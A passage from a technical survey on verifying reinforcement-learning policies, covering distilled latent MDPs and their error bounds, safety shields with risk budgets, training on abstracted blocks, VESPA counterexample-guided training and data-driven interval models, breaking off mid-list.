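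Policies with memory are also difficult to check, because the same sensor reading can lead to different actions depending on what happened before. A verifier that encloses all possible memory contents in a box also includes many that no history could produce, so it may report failures that can't occur. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead runs the policy to learn which memory contents arise, and estimates from samples how often the policy fails. The estimate comes with an error margin and a confidence level, so it is a statistical guarantee rather than a sound bound.

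## Can a small model learned from a policy's own experience be trusted?

Most of the checks described so far need the environment's equations or a complete list of its transitions. An engineer may have only a simulator or a robot on which the trained policy can run. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) use such runs to learn a small finite model that a model checker can analyse. The results are useful only if the engineer also knows how far they can be from the truth.

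### One policy for two models

The finite model is called a latent MDP because a neural network learns its states from data instead of an engineer defining them. A map $\phi$ turns each real state into a latent state, which is a string of bits. Nine bits allow 512 latent states. A second map $\psi$ turns latent actions into real ones, which matters when real actions are continuous, such as a motor's torque.

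The program runs the trained policy and records the states, actions, rewards and labels. It then trains a variational autoencoder, a neural network with an encoder that compresses each state into bits and a decoder that reconstructs the state from them. The same training also fits the latent MDP's rewards and transition probabilities, and a latent policy $\bar\pi$ that imitates the original one. Copying a policy into a simpler form is called distillation.

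In the latent MDP, the distilled policy chooses an action from the bits alone. In the real system, $\phi$ first computes the bits from the current state, and $\psi$ then translates the chosen action. The guarantees apply only to the distilled policy, so the engineer has to deploy it in place of the original network.

A known weakness of imitation is that a small mistake can take the distilled policy into states that the original never visits, and the recorded runs contain no examples of what to do there. Delgrange and colleagues propose two remedies. The original policy can train from random starting states, so that it behaves sensibly in more states. The distilled policy can also choose some of the actions during data collection, half of them at first and gradually fewer.

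### Two losses

Unlike an interval MDP, a latent MDP has a single distribution for each latent state and action, and two numbers measure how wrong it is on average. They extend a framework called DeepMDP, which Gelada and colleagues introduced in 2019. Let $\xi$ be the stationary distribution, which gives the share of time that the distilled policy spends in each real state, with each action, in the long run. The reward loss and the transition loss are

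$$L_R=\mathbb E_{(s,\bar a)\sim\xi}\big|R(s,\bar a)-\bar R(\phi(s),\bar a)\big|,\qquad L_P=\mathbb E_{(s,\bar a)\sim\xi}\, d_{TV}\big(\phi P(\cdot\mid s,\bar a),\,\bar P(\cdot\mid\phi(s),\bar a)\big).$$

Here $\phi P$ is the real distribution of the next latent state, and $\bar P$ is the model's. The total variation distance $d_{TV}$ between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set.

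Suppose a single latent state covers all temperatures of the machine with the hidden temperature, and uses the cool machine's probabilities of 0.3 for finishing and 0.1 for failing. When the machine is hot, both probabilities are actually 0.2, so the distance is 0.1. If the machine is hot in a tenth of all steps and cool in the rest, the transition loss is 0.01.

### From one-step errors to values

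The bounds concern discounted quantities. For a reachability property, entering the target after $t$ steps counts as $\gamma^t$ instead of 1, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Let $Q^T(s,\bar a)$ be the discounted probability of reaching the target $T$ when the run starts in $s$ with action $\bar a$ and then follows the distilled policy, and let $\bar Q^T$ be the same quantity in the latent MDP. Delgrange and colleagues prove that

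$$\mathbb E_{(s,\bar a)\sim\xi}\big|Q^T(s,\bar a)-\bar Q^T(\phi(s),\bar a)\big|\ \le\ \frac{\gamma L_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

The proof compares the two models one step at a time. Let $x$ be the average error on the left. Outside the target, each value is $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state. This expectation can differ between the models because they assign different values to the same next state or because they predict different next states. The first error averages $x$, because a state drawn from the stationary distribution is followed by another state with the same distribution. The second averages at most $L_P$, because the values lie between 0 and 1. So $x\le\gamma x+\gamma L_P$, and solving for $x$ gives the bound.

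For discounted rewards, scaled to lie between $-1/2$ and $1/2$, the same argument gives

$$\mathbb E_{(s,\bar a)\sim\xi}\big|Q(s,\bar a)-\bar Q(\phi(s),\bar a)\big|\ \le\ \frac{L_R+\gamma K_V L_P}{1-\gamma},\qquad K_V=\min\Big(\frac{\max|\bar R_{\bar\pi}|}{1-\gamma},\ \frac{K_R}{1-\gamma K_P}\Big).$$

The constant $K_R$ is the largest difference between the distilled policy's expected rewards in any two latent states, and $K_P$ is the largest total variation distance between their next-state distributions. A program can compute both from the latent MDP. (The first option for $K_V$ should be twice as large. Two latent states that always pay $1/2$ and $-1/2$ differ in value by $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the printed formula allows only half of that.)

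A third pair of bounds covers many properties at once. The bisimulation distance $d$ between two states is the largest difference in value that any formula of a suitable discounted logic can show between them, so it is 0 exactly when the states are bisimilar. One version, $d^{\ell}$, uses formulas about labels, and another, $d^{R}$, includes rewards. The average distance between a real state and its latent state satisfies

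$$\mathbb E_{s\sim\xi}\,d^{\ell}(s,\phi(s))\le\frac{\gamma L_P}{1-\gamma},\qquad \mathbb E_{s\sim\xi}\,d^{R}(s,\phi(s))\le L_R+\frac{\gamma L_P K_R}{1-\gamma K_P}.$$

### Estimating the losses from runs

Nobody can compute $L_P$ directly, because the real transition probabilities are unknown. A run shows only one next state at a time. The program therefore records how much probability the latent model gave to the latent state that actually came next, and averages the shortfall over $N$ steps:

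$$\hat L_P=\frac1N\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\Big[1-\bar P\big(\phi(s_{t+1})\mid\phi(s_t),\bar a_t\big)\Big].$$

The guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC). After at least $\ln(4/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ steps, the estimates of both losses are within $\varepsilon$ of their targets ("approximately") with probability at least $1-\delta$ ("probably"). With the paper's settings of $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.005$, the guarantee requires about 33,400 steps.

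The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires independent samples. Successive steps of one run are not independent, but the proof treats them as independent "in the limit". A strict guarantee for a finite run would also have to account for how quickly the influence of earlier states fades.

A larger problem is that $\hat L_P$ estimates an upper bound on $L_P$ that counts genuine randomness as error. Suppose the latent model of the machine is perfect, so that $L_P=0$. During careful attempts, the next state is *working*, *done* or *failed* with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the average shortfall is still $1-(0.36+0.09+0.01)=0.54$. The estimate is close to zero only if the model predicts nearly every next latent state with near certainty.

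### How small the losses have to be

Dividing by $1-\gamma$ makes the bound very sensitive to small losses. The table gives the bound on the average error in a discounted reachability probability, $\gamma L_P/(1-\gamma)$.

| Transition loss | $\gamma=0.9$ | $\gamma=0.99$ | $\gamma=0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 9.9 | 99.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 9.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.099 | 0.999 |

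With a discount factor of 0.99, a transition loss of 0.01 gives almost no information about a probability, and even a loss of 0.001 allows an average error of up to about 0.1.

Estimation errors grow by the same factor. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the uncertainty in the estimate alone adds 0.99 to the bound, and reducing that to 0.01 would require about 330 million steps.

A smaller discount factor tightens the bound but gives less weight to late failures. With $\gamma=0.99$, a policy that always crashes at step 300 has a discounted failure probability of only 0.05. Dividing the discounted probability by $\gamma^k$ gives an upper bound on the ordinary probability of failure within $k$ steps. For 100 steps, this multiplies the discounted probability by 2.7 if $\gamma=0.99$, but by more than 37,000 if $\gamma=0.9$.

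### Resets and labels

The theorems assume that the MDP is ergodic, meaning that under any policy the system settles into the same long-run pattern wherever it starts. The machine is not ergodic, because it ends in *done* or *failed* and stays there. Its long-run share of time in *working* is zero, so its attempts would not count toward the losses. Starting a new task after each ending fixes this, and episodic reinforcement learning already does so. Without ergodicity, the guarantees cover only the states in which the system finally settles.

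The map $\phi$ must also preserve labels, so that no latent state contains both safe and failed real states. Delgrange and colleagues ensure this by reserving some of the bits for the labels and copying the labels from the real state. The assumption then holds by construction if a program can tell from the real state whether it counts as a failure.

### What an average can hide

The losses are averages over the states the policy visits, so a dangerous state that the policy rarely visits can contribute almost nothing to them.

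Suppose a car drives for 1,000 steps per episode and meets ice with probability 0.0001 at each step. If it meets ice, it always crashes at the next step. The latent model puts icy and dry roads into the same latent state and predicts that the car never crashes. This prediction is always wrong on ice, but the car spends only about one step in 10,000 there, so the transition loss is 0.0001. For $\gamma=0.99$, the theorem bounds the average error by 0.0099.

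This bound is correct. From a dry road, the discounted probability of crashing is about 0.0097, and the model gives 0. But the car crashes in about 9.5% of episodes, and from an icy state it crashes every time. A test of 33,400 steps would encounter ice about three times, and an estimate with a tolerance of 0.01 could not distinguish a loss of 0.0001 from zero.

Delgrange and colleagues also give a bound for individual states. If two real states $s_1$ and $s_2$ share a latent state, their discounted reachability probabilities satisfy

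$$|V^T(s_1)-V^T(s_2)|\ \le\ \frac{\gamma L_P}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac1{\xi(s_1)}+\frac1{\xi(s_2)}\right).$$

The proof uses the fact that the error at one state, multiplied by the share of time the policy spends there, cannot exceed the average error. For an icy state with a share of 0.0001, this guarantees only that the model's error is at most 99. The later paper *Deep SPI* points out that the bound is undefined in a continuous state space when a point has a share of zero, as each point usually does.

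The start of an episode has a similar problem, although every run passes through it. If every episode begins in the same state and never returns to it, that state's share of time is one divided by the average episode length. With episodes of 200 steps and $\gamma=0.99$, the model's error at the start is at most $200\times99\times L_P$. Reducing this bound to 0.1 would require a transition loss $L_P$ of about 0.000005.

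Worst-case bounds don't rely on averages, but they require more knowledge. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) bounds the largest error in the optimal value over all states. The bound is the sum of the error from incomplete learning in the abstract model and the error from the abstraction, divided by $1-\gamma$. Rosas suggests refining the abstraction once the learning error has fallen to the size of the abstraction error. The experiments use only small problems with finitely many states and actions, where a program can compare all of them.

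### The 2021 experiments

Delgrange and colleagues tested their method on five standard control tasks: a cart-pole, a pendulum, a car that must build up momentum to climb a hill (MountainCar), a two-jointed arm that must swing upwards (Acrobot) and a spacecraft that must land (LunarLander). The real states had two to eight variables, and the latent states had 9 to 16 bits, which allows 512 to 65,536 latent states.

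The distilled policies eventually earned about as much reward as the originals. The reward losses were low, but most of the estimated transition losses were between 0.2 and 0.6. Delgrange and colleagues treat these losses as upper bounds on the expected bisimulation distance. For the distance based on labels, their theorem supports this only if $\gamma$ is at most 0.5. At $\gamma=0.99$, the theorem multiplies the transition losses by 99, which gives bounds of about 20 to 59 on a distance that cannot exceed 1.

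Part of the estimated loss comes from the randomness discussed above. Grouping states creates some of this randomness even if the real system is deterministic. For example, if a car takes several steps to cross a block, the latent state shows only that it sometimes stays in the block and sometimes leaves.

The autoencoder is trained to maximise a score for how well it reproduces the recorded runs. This score contains a substitute for the transition loss, so a good score does not by itself imply a small bound. The encoder can also collapse, sending nearly every state to the same latent state, which makes the next latent state easy to predict but discards most of the information about the original states. To prevent this, the researchers rewarded the encoder for using many latent states, introduced the transition term gradually and replayed rare cases more often.

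### The Wasserstein version

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, put the reward and transition losses directly into the training objective. The objective is based on the Wasserstein distance between the original policy's transitions and the latent model's. Another term brings the long-run behaviour of the original and distilled policies closer together. This term is needed because training measures the losses on states that the original policy visits, but the guarantee requires them to be measured on states that the distilled policy visits. If the distilled policy generates the runs, the objective contains exactly the losses in the theorem.

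The 2021 network predicted each bit of the next latent state independently, which the new version also corrects. Delgrange and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that has one bit for "goal", one for "unsafe" and one to distinguish two unsafe states. The system moves to the goal with probability 1/2 and to each unsafe state with probability 1/4. Independent bits give the goal a probability of only 3/16 and give a total of 3/8 to combinations that correspond to no state, such as "goal" and "unsafe" together. In 2021, the researchers had to discard the learned probabilities and count transitions in 200,000 new steps instead. In the 2023 model, each bit depends on the ones before it, so this count is unnecessary.

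Distillation became up to ten times faster, and the encoder no longer collapsed. The table shows the models that the researchers selected for verification, with $\gamma=0.99$. The last column shows the result of applying the reachability theorem to the measured losses.

| Task | Latent states | Transition loss | Discounted failure probability in the latent model | Bound on the average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
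| CartPole | 512 | 0.400 | 0.032 | 39.6 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.382 | 0 | 37.8 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.649 | 0.002 | 64.3 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.131 | 0.070 | 13.0 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.540 | 0.035 | 53.4 |

The failure probabilities are exact for the latent models, apart from numerical error, but the bounds in the last column are too large to transfer any of them to the real systems.

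The discount also makes some of the failure probabilities look small. In Acrobot, failure means that the episode ends before the arm reaches its target. If episodes last 500 steps, each failure is weighted by only $0.99^{500}=0.0066$, so a discounted probability of 0.0022 would be consistent with failure in a third of all episodes.

There is better, though not conclusive, evidence that the models are useful. The researchers compared the discounted reward from the start in the latent model with the average over real runs. The difference was 0.04 for LunarLander and between 2.2 and 4.3 for the other tasks. With rewards scaled as the theory assumes, these values can range from −50 to 50, so the models were far more accurate on this measure than the theorem guarantees. But a model can match the average reward and still be wrong about rare failures. The researchers also found that policies that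 are very sensitive to noise, such as those for simulated robots, took a lot of work to distil.

### Changing the policy

At best, a latent model is accurate for the policy that generated its data. A new policy chosen using the model may visit states that the old one avoided, where the model may be wrong. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) describes a model that predicts a reward of 20 in a region where the true rewards are negative. The old policy almost never goes there, so the mistake barely affects the losses, but the best policy according to the model goes straight to that region.

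Their solution, a form of safe policy improvement (SPI), limits how much the policy can change at once. Let $D$ be the largest factor by which the new policy raises the probability of any action in any state, and let $H$ be the average length of an episode under the old policy. If $D<1/\gamma$, the new policy's expected discounted reward from the start differs between the real system and the model by at most

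$$H\cdot\frac{L_R/\gamma+K_V L_P}{1/D-\gamma},\qquad K_V=\frac{K_R}{1-\gamma K_P}.$$

The losses come from the old policy's data, so the engineer can compute the bound before trying the new policy. A second theorem uses this result to show that any improvement in the model larger than a similar error term is also an improvement in reality.

For $\gamma=0.99$, the condition $D<1/\gamma$ means that one update can increase an action's probability by at most about 1% in relative terms. Suppose an update increases action probabilities by at most 0.5%, episodes last 100 steps, the reward loss is zero, $K_V=1$ and the transition loss is 0.001. The difference between the model and reality is then at most about 20, on the scale from −50 to 50. Larger losses or a larger $K_V$ quickly make the bound useless.

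The bound for individual states is not well defined in continuous spaces, so Delgrange and colleagues also give a replacement that is. If the losses are small, states with similar latent representations have similar values, except for a small fraction of the states that the old policy visits. That fraction can still include rare dangerous states.

The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, builds on PPO, a widely used training method that discourages large policy changes. DeepSPI subtracts the learned model's errors from the estimated benefit of each action, so that PPO's limit also applies to changes in the representation. Because PPO only discourages changes beyond the limit and does not forbid them, DeepSPI does not strictly enforce the theorem's condition.

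In a small maze with two corridors, the same move in the end cell brings a large reward in one corridor and a larger loss in the other. PPO learned to represent the two end cells identically, so it could only act cautiously in both, for a return of about 4.8. DeepSPI represented them differently and earned about 8. On 57 Atari games with added randomness, DeepSPI scored better overall than both PPO alone and PPO with the original DeepMDP losses, and its transition losses were lower than those of the DeepMDP version. A variant that trained the policy on runs generated by the learned model had a lower median score than either PPO baseline.

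These scores measure how well the policies play, not how tight the bounds are. The latent states in the Atari experiments are also continuous, so a model checker could not list them. To verify such a policy, an engineer would still have to build a finite abstraction of the learned model.

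## How can a policy be trained so that the finite model's guarantee covers it?

If a check after training fails, the engineer has to train another policy and hope that it passes. A finite model that is available earlier can influence the training itself. There are four main ways to use one, and they give different guarantees:

| Use of the finite model | Guarantee | Policy it covers | Starts to hold |
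|---|---|---|---|
| Shield that blocks risky actions | Failure is impossible, or its probability stays below a limit | Any policy, while the shield stays on | At the first training step |
| Training on blocks | The requirement used in the check | The trained policy, which sees only the current block | When a check succeeds |
| Failed checks as training data | The requirement used in the check | The policy that passes | When a check succeeds |
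| Plan over learned policies | Near-optimal discounted reward, with high probability | The plan together with its low-level policies | When learning ends |

### Blocking unsafe actions

A shield sits between the learning program and the environment and blocks actions that are too risky according to the finite model. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) build shields for requirements that a run must never violate. Their finite model records what may happen after each action, without probabilities, and it must include everything the real system can do. A program then solves a game in which the environment picks the next observation and the controller picks the action. A state is winning if the controller can avoid failure forever from there, whatever the environment does. The shield allows exactly those actions that are certain to lead to another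 winning state.

In their example, a program learns to run a 100-litre hot water tank using little energy. Up to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. Once the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states, and the resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. The learning program can be trained without any of this information.

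The shield can either give the learning program a list of allowed actions or replace any unsafe action the program chooses. With replacement, the program may never learn to avoid unsafe actions. If it credits the reward to the action it originally chose, an unsafe action can even become part of its best policy. Penalising unsafe choices discourages them but does not rule them out. The shield has to stay on after training because the guarantee covers the policy only in combination with the shield.

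This type of shield can greatly reduce reward because it blocks every action that might eventually make failure unavoidable, even if the probability is one in a billion. If noise can cause a failure whatever the controller does, there are no winning states and no shield exists.

### Why a limit on each action is not enough

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) describes a shield that allows some risk by comparing each action with the safest one available. A model checker first computes the probability of staying safe after each action, assuming that the agent follows the safest possible policy from then on. Suppose this probability is 0.95 for one action and 0.70 for another, and the shield allows any action with at least 90% of the highest probability. The minimum is then $0.9\times0.95=0.855$, so the shield blocks the second action.

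Jansen and colleagues' own rule allows an action with failure probability $f$ if $\delta f\le f_{\min}$, where $f_{\min}$ is the lowest failure probability available and $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1. In the example, the failure probabilities are 0.05 and 0.30, so the rule blocks the second action whenever $\delta$ is above 1/6. With $\delta=0.9$, it would also block an action with a safety probability of 0.90, because that action's failure probability of 0.10 is twice the minimum. The 90% rule allows this action.

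Jansen and colleagues tested shielded learning on the arcade game Pac-Man and a warehouse with service robots. It produced better policies with fewer safety violations than learning without a shield, and needed orders of magnitude fewer episodes. Shielding can increase reward because the learning program spends less time on attempts that end in failure.

However, a relative rule does not bound the risk of a whole run. Let $V(s)$ be the highest probability of staying safe from state $s$, and suppose that the shield allows any action that keeps at least 99% of it:

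$$\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,V(s')\ \ge\ 0.99\,V(s).$$

Each step can lose another 1%, so after $n$ steps the rule guarantees only $0.99^n\,V(s_0)$. For 100 steps, this is 37% of the best value. The loss can be this large. Suppose an agent can either stand still without risk or move with a 1% chance of a fatal fall. It can always stand still, so $V=1$ and the shield allows every move. An agent that moves 100 times survives with probability 0.37.

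A safe shield may also need to remember earlier choices. In an example from *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026), an agent makes two decisions and then faces an unavoidable 10% chance of failure. At each decision, it can choose an action that adds a 10% chance of failing immediately. Its probability of failure is 10% if it takes neither risk, 19% if it takes one and 27.1% if it takes both. If the limit is 20%, the second risk is acceptable only if the agent declined the first.

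### Risk budgets

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this problem by adding a risk budget to the state. The budget $q$ is the probability of failure that the rest of the run may still have, and it starts at the overall limit $p$. Before each step, the learning program chooses the probability $x_a$ of each action $a$, and also a budget $b(s')$ for every possible next state. The shield accepts the choice if

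$$\sum_a x_a\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,b(s')\ \le\ q\qquad\text{and}\qquad b(s')\ge\beta(s')\ \text{ for every } s'.$$

Here $\beta(s')$ is an upper bound on the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve from $s'$. The second condition ensures that the agent never has a budget it cannot stay within. Before training, a program computes $\beta$ with interval iteration, because ordinary value iteration could return a value that is too low.

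As with a certificate function, the expected budget never rises, so it is at most $p$ after any number of steps. Every failed run has a budget of 1 because $\beta=1$ in a failure state, so the probability of failure is also at most $p$. This bound holds for every policy the learning program tries, so the guarantee covers training as well as later use.

With $p=0.05$, the agent that risks a 1% chance of falling with every move has a budget $b$ of 0.0404 after one move, the largest value that satisfies $0.01\times1+0.99\,b\le0.05$. After five moves, the probability of failure is 0.049 and about 0.001 of the budget is left, which allows a sixth move only with a probability of about 0.1. The relative rule would have allowed all 100 moves.

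Heck and colleagues show that adding up the risks along only the path the agent takes can fail to keep its overall risk within the limit. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a safe exit and a fatal one, and the limit on the probability of failure is 0.5. The probability of entering the first room and then dying is 0.5 if the agent picks the fatal exit there, so a running total allows that choice. The same is true of the second room. An agent that always picks the fatal exit is therefore certain to die, even though its running total stays within the limit on either path.

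Heck and colleagues use this example to prove that no shield can both keep every policy within such a limit and leave every safe policy unchanged. A policy that takes the fatal exit only in the first room is safe, and so is one that takes it only in the second. But when the agent is in one room, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the other. With a risk budget, the learning program has to set each room's budget before the toss. It can give one room a budget of 1 and the other a budget of 0, but it can't give both rooms a budget of 1.

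### What shields cost

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if $\beta$ is exact, the best policy under the risk-budget shield is also the best of all the safe policies. If $\beta$ is slightly too high, the best policy under the shield loses only a little reward, provided that some policy is strictly safer than the safety limit requires.

Learning can be slower, however, because the budget enlarges both the state and the choice of actions. The researchers tested their shield with the training method PPO on a media-streaming problem, several grid worlds and a version of Pac-Man, with limits on failure between 0.001 and 0.05. The shielded agents stayed within the limit throughout training. On most tasks they learned slightly more slowly than unshielded agents. The difference was larger in a grid where the direct route to the goal is too risky and the agent must detour around lava, but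 there too the reward eventually came close to its maximum of 1. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two common methods that limit expected cost, earned less than the shielded agents on every task.

Heck and colleagues shield existing policies without requiring them to declare a budget. Their program starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions. It then goes through logs of the policy's past choices and permits each choice, one at a time, for the history that led to it. After each addition, it computes the highest failure probability of any policy the shield now allows, and withdraws the permission if that probability exceeds the limit. The method also works without logs if the shield blocks a new choice the first time and the program checks whether to permit it in the next episode. The program waits because updating the shield during an episode could allow unsafe policies.

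The table shows results for policies trained without regard to safety. Each pair gives the probability of failure and the share of the policy's choices that the shield allowed. The relative rule here limits how much risk an action may add, instead of using a factor.

| Task | Limit | No shield | Safest actions only | Relative rule | Shield built from logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0, 2% | 0, 2% | 0.100, 20% |
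| Power management | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0, 77% | 0.479, about 100% | 0.050, 85% |
| Drone delivery, small | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0, 21% | 0.240, about 100% | 0.200, 66% |
| Drone delivery, large | 0.2 | 0.912 | 0, 16% | 0.139, 92% | 0.200, 74% |

The relative rule had almost no effect on two of the tasks, where the policies still exceeded the limit. In the corridor, it was as strict as the shield that allows only the safest actions. It worked well on the large delivery task, where it allowed more choices than the shield built from logs and still met the limit, although the rule did not guarantee this. The shields built from logs always met the limit, but the order of the logged choices matters because permitting a useless risk early can use up the allowance for a useful one.

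### Shields for continuous states

Risk budgets need a finite model with known probabilities. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend them to models with ambiguity sets. The shield can observe just the current block, so the original system may have infinitely many states. For each action and choice of budgets, it replaces the expected next budget with the highest value that any distribution $\gamma$ in the ambiguity set gives:

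$$\max_{\gamma\in\Gamma_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}\gamma(s')\,b(s').$$

If the abstraction is sound, the true expected budget is at most this number and the earlier proof still holds. The shield then allows only safe policies, including every policy that is safe in the worst case.

A coarse model can make this worst case too pessimistic. Suppose the limit on the failure probability for the machine from the earlier examples is 0.4. Always being careful gives a failure probability of 0.25, so the shield can allow some gambling. For instance, the machine can gamble immediately with probability 0.6 and otherwise be careful until it finishes, which gives a failure probability of $0.6\times0.5+0.4\times0.25=0.4$. Now suppose heat makes failure more likely and a single block covers all temperatures. The worst-case probability of failure is then 0.5 for both actions, so no shield exists for a limit of 0.4.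 The engineer has to split the block by temperature before training can begin.

Some methods for continuous states have weaker guarantees. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) divides the state space into cells and solves a safety game much like the one for the water tank. It handles systems that mix continuous motion with jumps, but it uses simulations to approximate where the system can go from each cell. A simulation can miss a possible successor, so the resulting shield is not strictly proven safe. The tool also compresses the shield into a decision tree, because a fine grid takes a lot of memory.

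*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) describes a shield that keeps the next state in a safe set with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. This limit on risk is absolute rather than relative, but it applies to each step separately, so the risks add up over a run. To guarantee a 95% probability of staying safe over 100 steps, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about 0.0005.

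Some of this work is now automatic. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the finite model of a grid world with a single command and computes the shield once, before training. In one of its test environments, an opponent tries to catch the agent. The model is a stochastic game with a worst-case opponent, so the agent can learn its task without also having to learn to escape by trial and error.

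### Training on blocks

Instead of correcting a policy from outside, an engineer can make the policy itself easier to check. Jin, Tian and colleagues did this in *Trainify* (2022). As König, Marton and colleagues (2026) describe it in *VESPA*, the method repeats four steps:

1. Divide the state space into finitely many blocks.
2. Train a neural network that receives the current block instead of the exact state.
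3. Check the trained policy on the finite model whose states are those blocks.
4. If the check fails, split the blocks where the violation occurs, and train a new network from scratch.

The network receives the same input everywhere in a block, so a single query gives its output for the whole block. When Bacci and Parker check an ordinary network, much of the work is finding where its decision changes within a box. Here the model only has to account for the different places the system can move to from a block.

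The deployed policy must also take only the block as input. If the network were given the exact state for smoother control, the proof would no longer apply. This approach differs from Delgrange and colleagues' latent models, where a distilled policy imitates one trained on exact states.

A policy that uses the same action throughout a block loses reward when the block's states need different actions, as in the earlier example with the reversed actions. Smaller blocks therefore allow better policies but make the model larger.

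A failed check can mean that the blocks are too coarse or that the network has learned a bad policy. Splitting the blocks directly fixes only the first problem. It helps with the second only if training on the new blocks happens to produce a better policy, so the loop may never produce a proof. Retraining from scratch also discards everything the previous network learned. There is no guarantee during training, so the early attempts should be run in a simulator.

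### Turning failed checks into training data

VESPA keeps the existing policy and uses the failed check to improve it. It works on decision trees, which choose an action by asking a series of questions such as whether the pole's tilt is below a certain angle. Each possible sequence of answers corresponds to a box of states in which the tree always takes the same action, so the policy comes with its own partition. VESPA repeats three steps:

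1. It computes boxes or similar shapes that enclose every state the system can reach, one time step after another, and looks for violations.
2. From each violation, it works backwards through the recorded actions to find the states that led to it.
3. It continues training the tree, starting about half of the episodes from those earlier states and the rest from the usual ones.

Going back several steps matters because an agent that has already failed can't learn how to avoid the failure. The number of steps depends on the task. It was 10 for the cart-pole, but all 200 for a car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill, because a car that arrives too late may have gone wrong at the start.

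Both environments are deterministic, so VESPA doesn't compute probabilities and proves that every start state meets the requirement within 200 steps. A system with random faults would need a different check, such as the one Bacci and Parker use.

| | Car on a hill | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|
| Before VESPA | 55.7% of start regions proven | 63.8 steps proven on average |
| After VESPA | Fully proven in 53 of 60 runs | At least 92.7 steps proven on average |
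| Same loop without counterexamples | Fully proven in 46 of 60 runs | At least 85.2 steps proven on average |
| Average reward before and after VESPA | 84 and 92 | 496 and 423 |

On the car task, most of the success came from continuing the training and checking again, as the comparison without counterexamples shows. Using counterexamples added seven successful runs and shortened the process slightly. The 60 runs started from only six different policies, so they are not 60 independent tests.

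On the cart-pole, no run produced a proof for all 200 steps. The verifier ran out of memory in 40 of 48 runs, so the averages are lower bounds and the final policies may be safe for longer. This was also the only task on which VESPA reduced reward. König and colleagues suggest that this is because training episodes ended after 200 steps, while reward is counted for up to 500.

In the same tests, one decision tree had a near-perfect average reward on the cart-pole, but it failed within 200 steps from 12 of 100 million sampled start states. A test of 1,000 episodes would almost certainly have shown no failures.

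### Planning over learned policies

A finite model can also divide a large task into small ones. A plan specifies which block to go to next, and a separate learned policy controls the system until it leaves the current block. *Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) studies when such a plan works in the original system, which may have infinitely many states.

The main condition is that some low-level policy must be able to carry out each move in the abstract model. If an abstract action leads from the hall to the kitchen with high probability, some low-level policy must get from the hall to the kitchen with high probability and in few steps. The number of steps matters because the theory uses discounted rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a crossing that succeeds with probability 0.9 after 10 steps counts as $0.9\times0.99^{10}=0.81$, but the same crossing in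 100 steps counts as only 0.33.

The chance of getting to the kitchen may also depend on which door the robot used to enter the hall. The transition probabilities in the abstract model therefore depend on the previous block as well as the current one. This distinguishes robots that came from the garden from those that came from the stairs, but not robots that entered at different points on the same border.

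If the conditions hold, the low-level policies can be learned separately and combined into a policy with a near-optimal discounted reward. Each low-level policy solves a constrained problem, maximising one reward while keeping others above set levels. Cipollone and colleagues give an algorithm, RARL, that learns such policies from polynomially many samples and reaches a near-optimal result with high probability. RARL can correct abstract rewards that are too optimistic, but it can't change which states belong to which block. A poor choice of blocks can therefore still reduce the reward, for example if the best route in the original system has no counterpart in the plan.

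To bound the probability of failure, which a near-optimal reward does not do, an engineer could prove that each low-level policy reaches the next block safely with at least a certain probability. If a plan uses three such policies and each succeeds with probability at least 0.95, the plan succeeds with probability at least $0.95^3 \approx 0.857$. But each of these bounds has to hold from every state in which the previous policy may end. Suppose a policy always succeeds from nine tenths of its entry points and always fails from the rest. Its average success rate over all entry points is 90%, but if the previous policy always leaves the robot at an entry point from which this one fails, the plan always fails.

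## What remains of the guarantee when the model comes from data or is wrong?

A guarantee from a finite model applies to the real system only if the model's ambiguity sets contain the real next-state distributions. Most of the methods above compute those sets from a known equation. An engineer who has only a simulator or a log of past runs must estimate them. The estimates can be wrong because the sample was unlucky or because the model leaves something out, and statistics can bound only the risk of an unlucky sample.

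### Intervals from samples

What the engineer must know in advance depends on the system. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes two cases. If the system is linear with known matrices, only the noise distribution has to come from data. If the dynamics are nonlinear and unknown, the engineer still needs an upper bound $L$ on the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the next state can change relative to a change in the current state.

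Badings, Gracia and colleagues (2026), in *DARSY*, present a tool for the second case. For each cell $s$, action $a$ and successor $s'$, it estimates a probability interval in four steps:

1. It runs the simulator $M$ times from the cell with action $a$ and records the next states.
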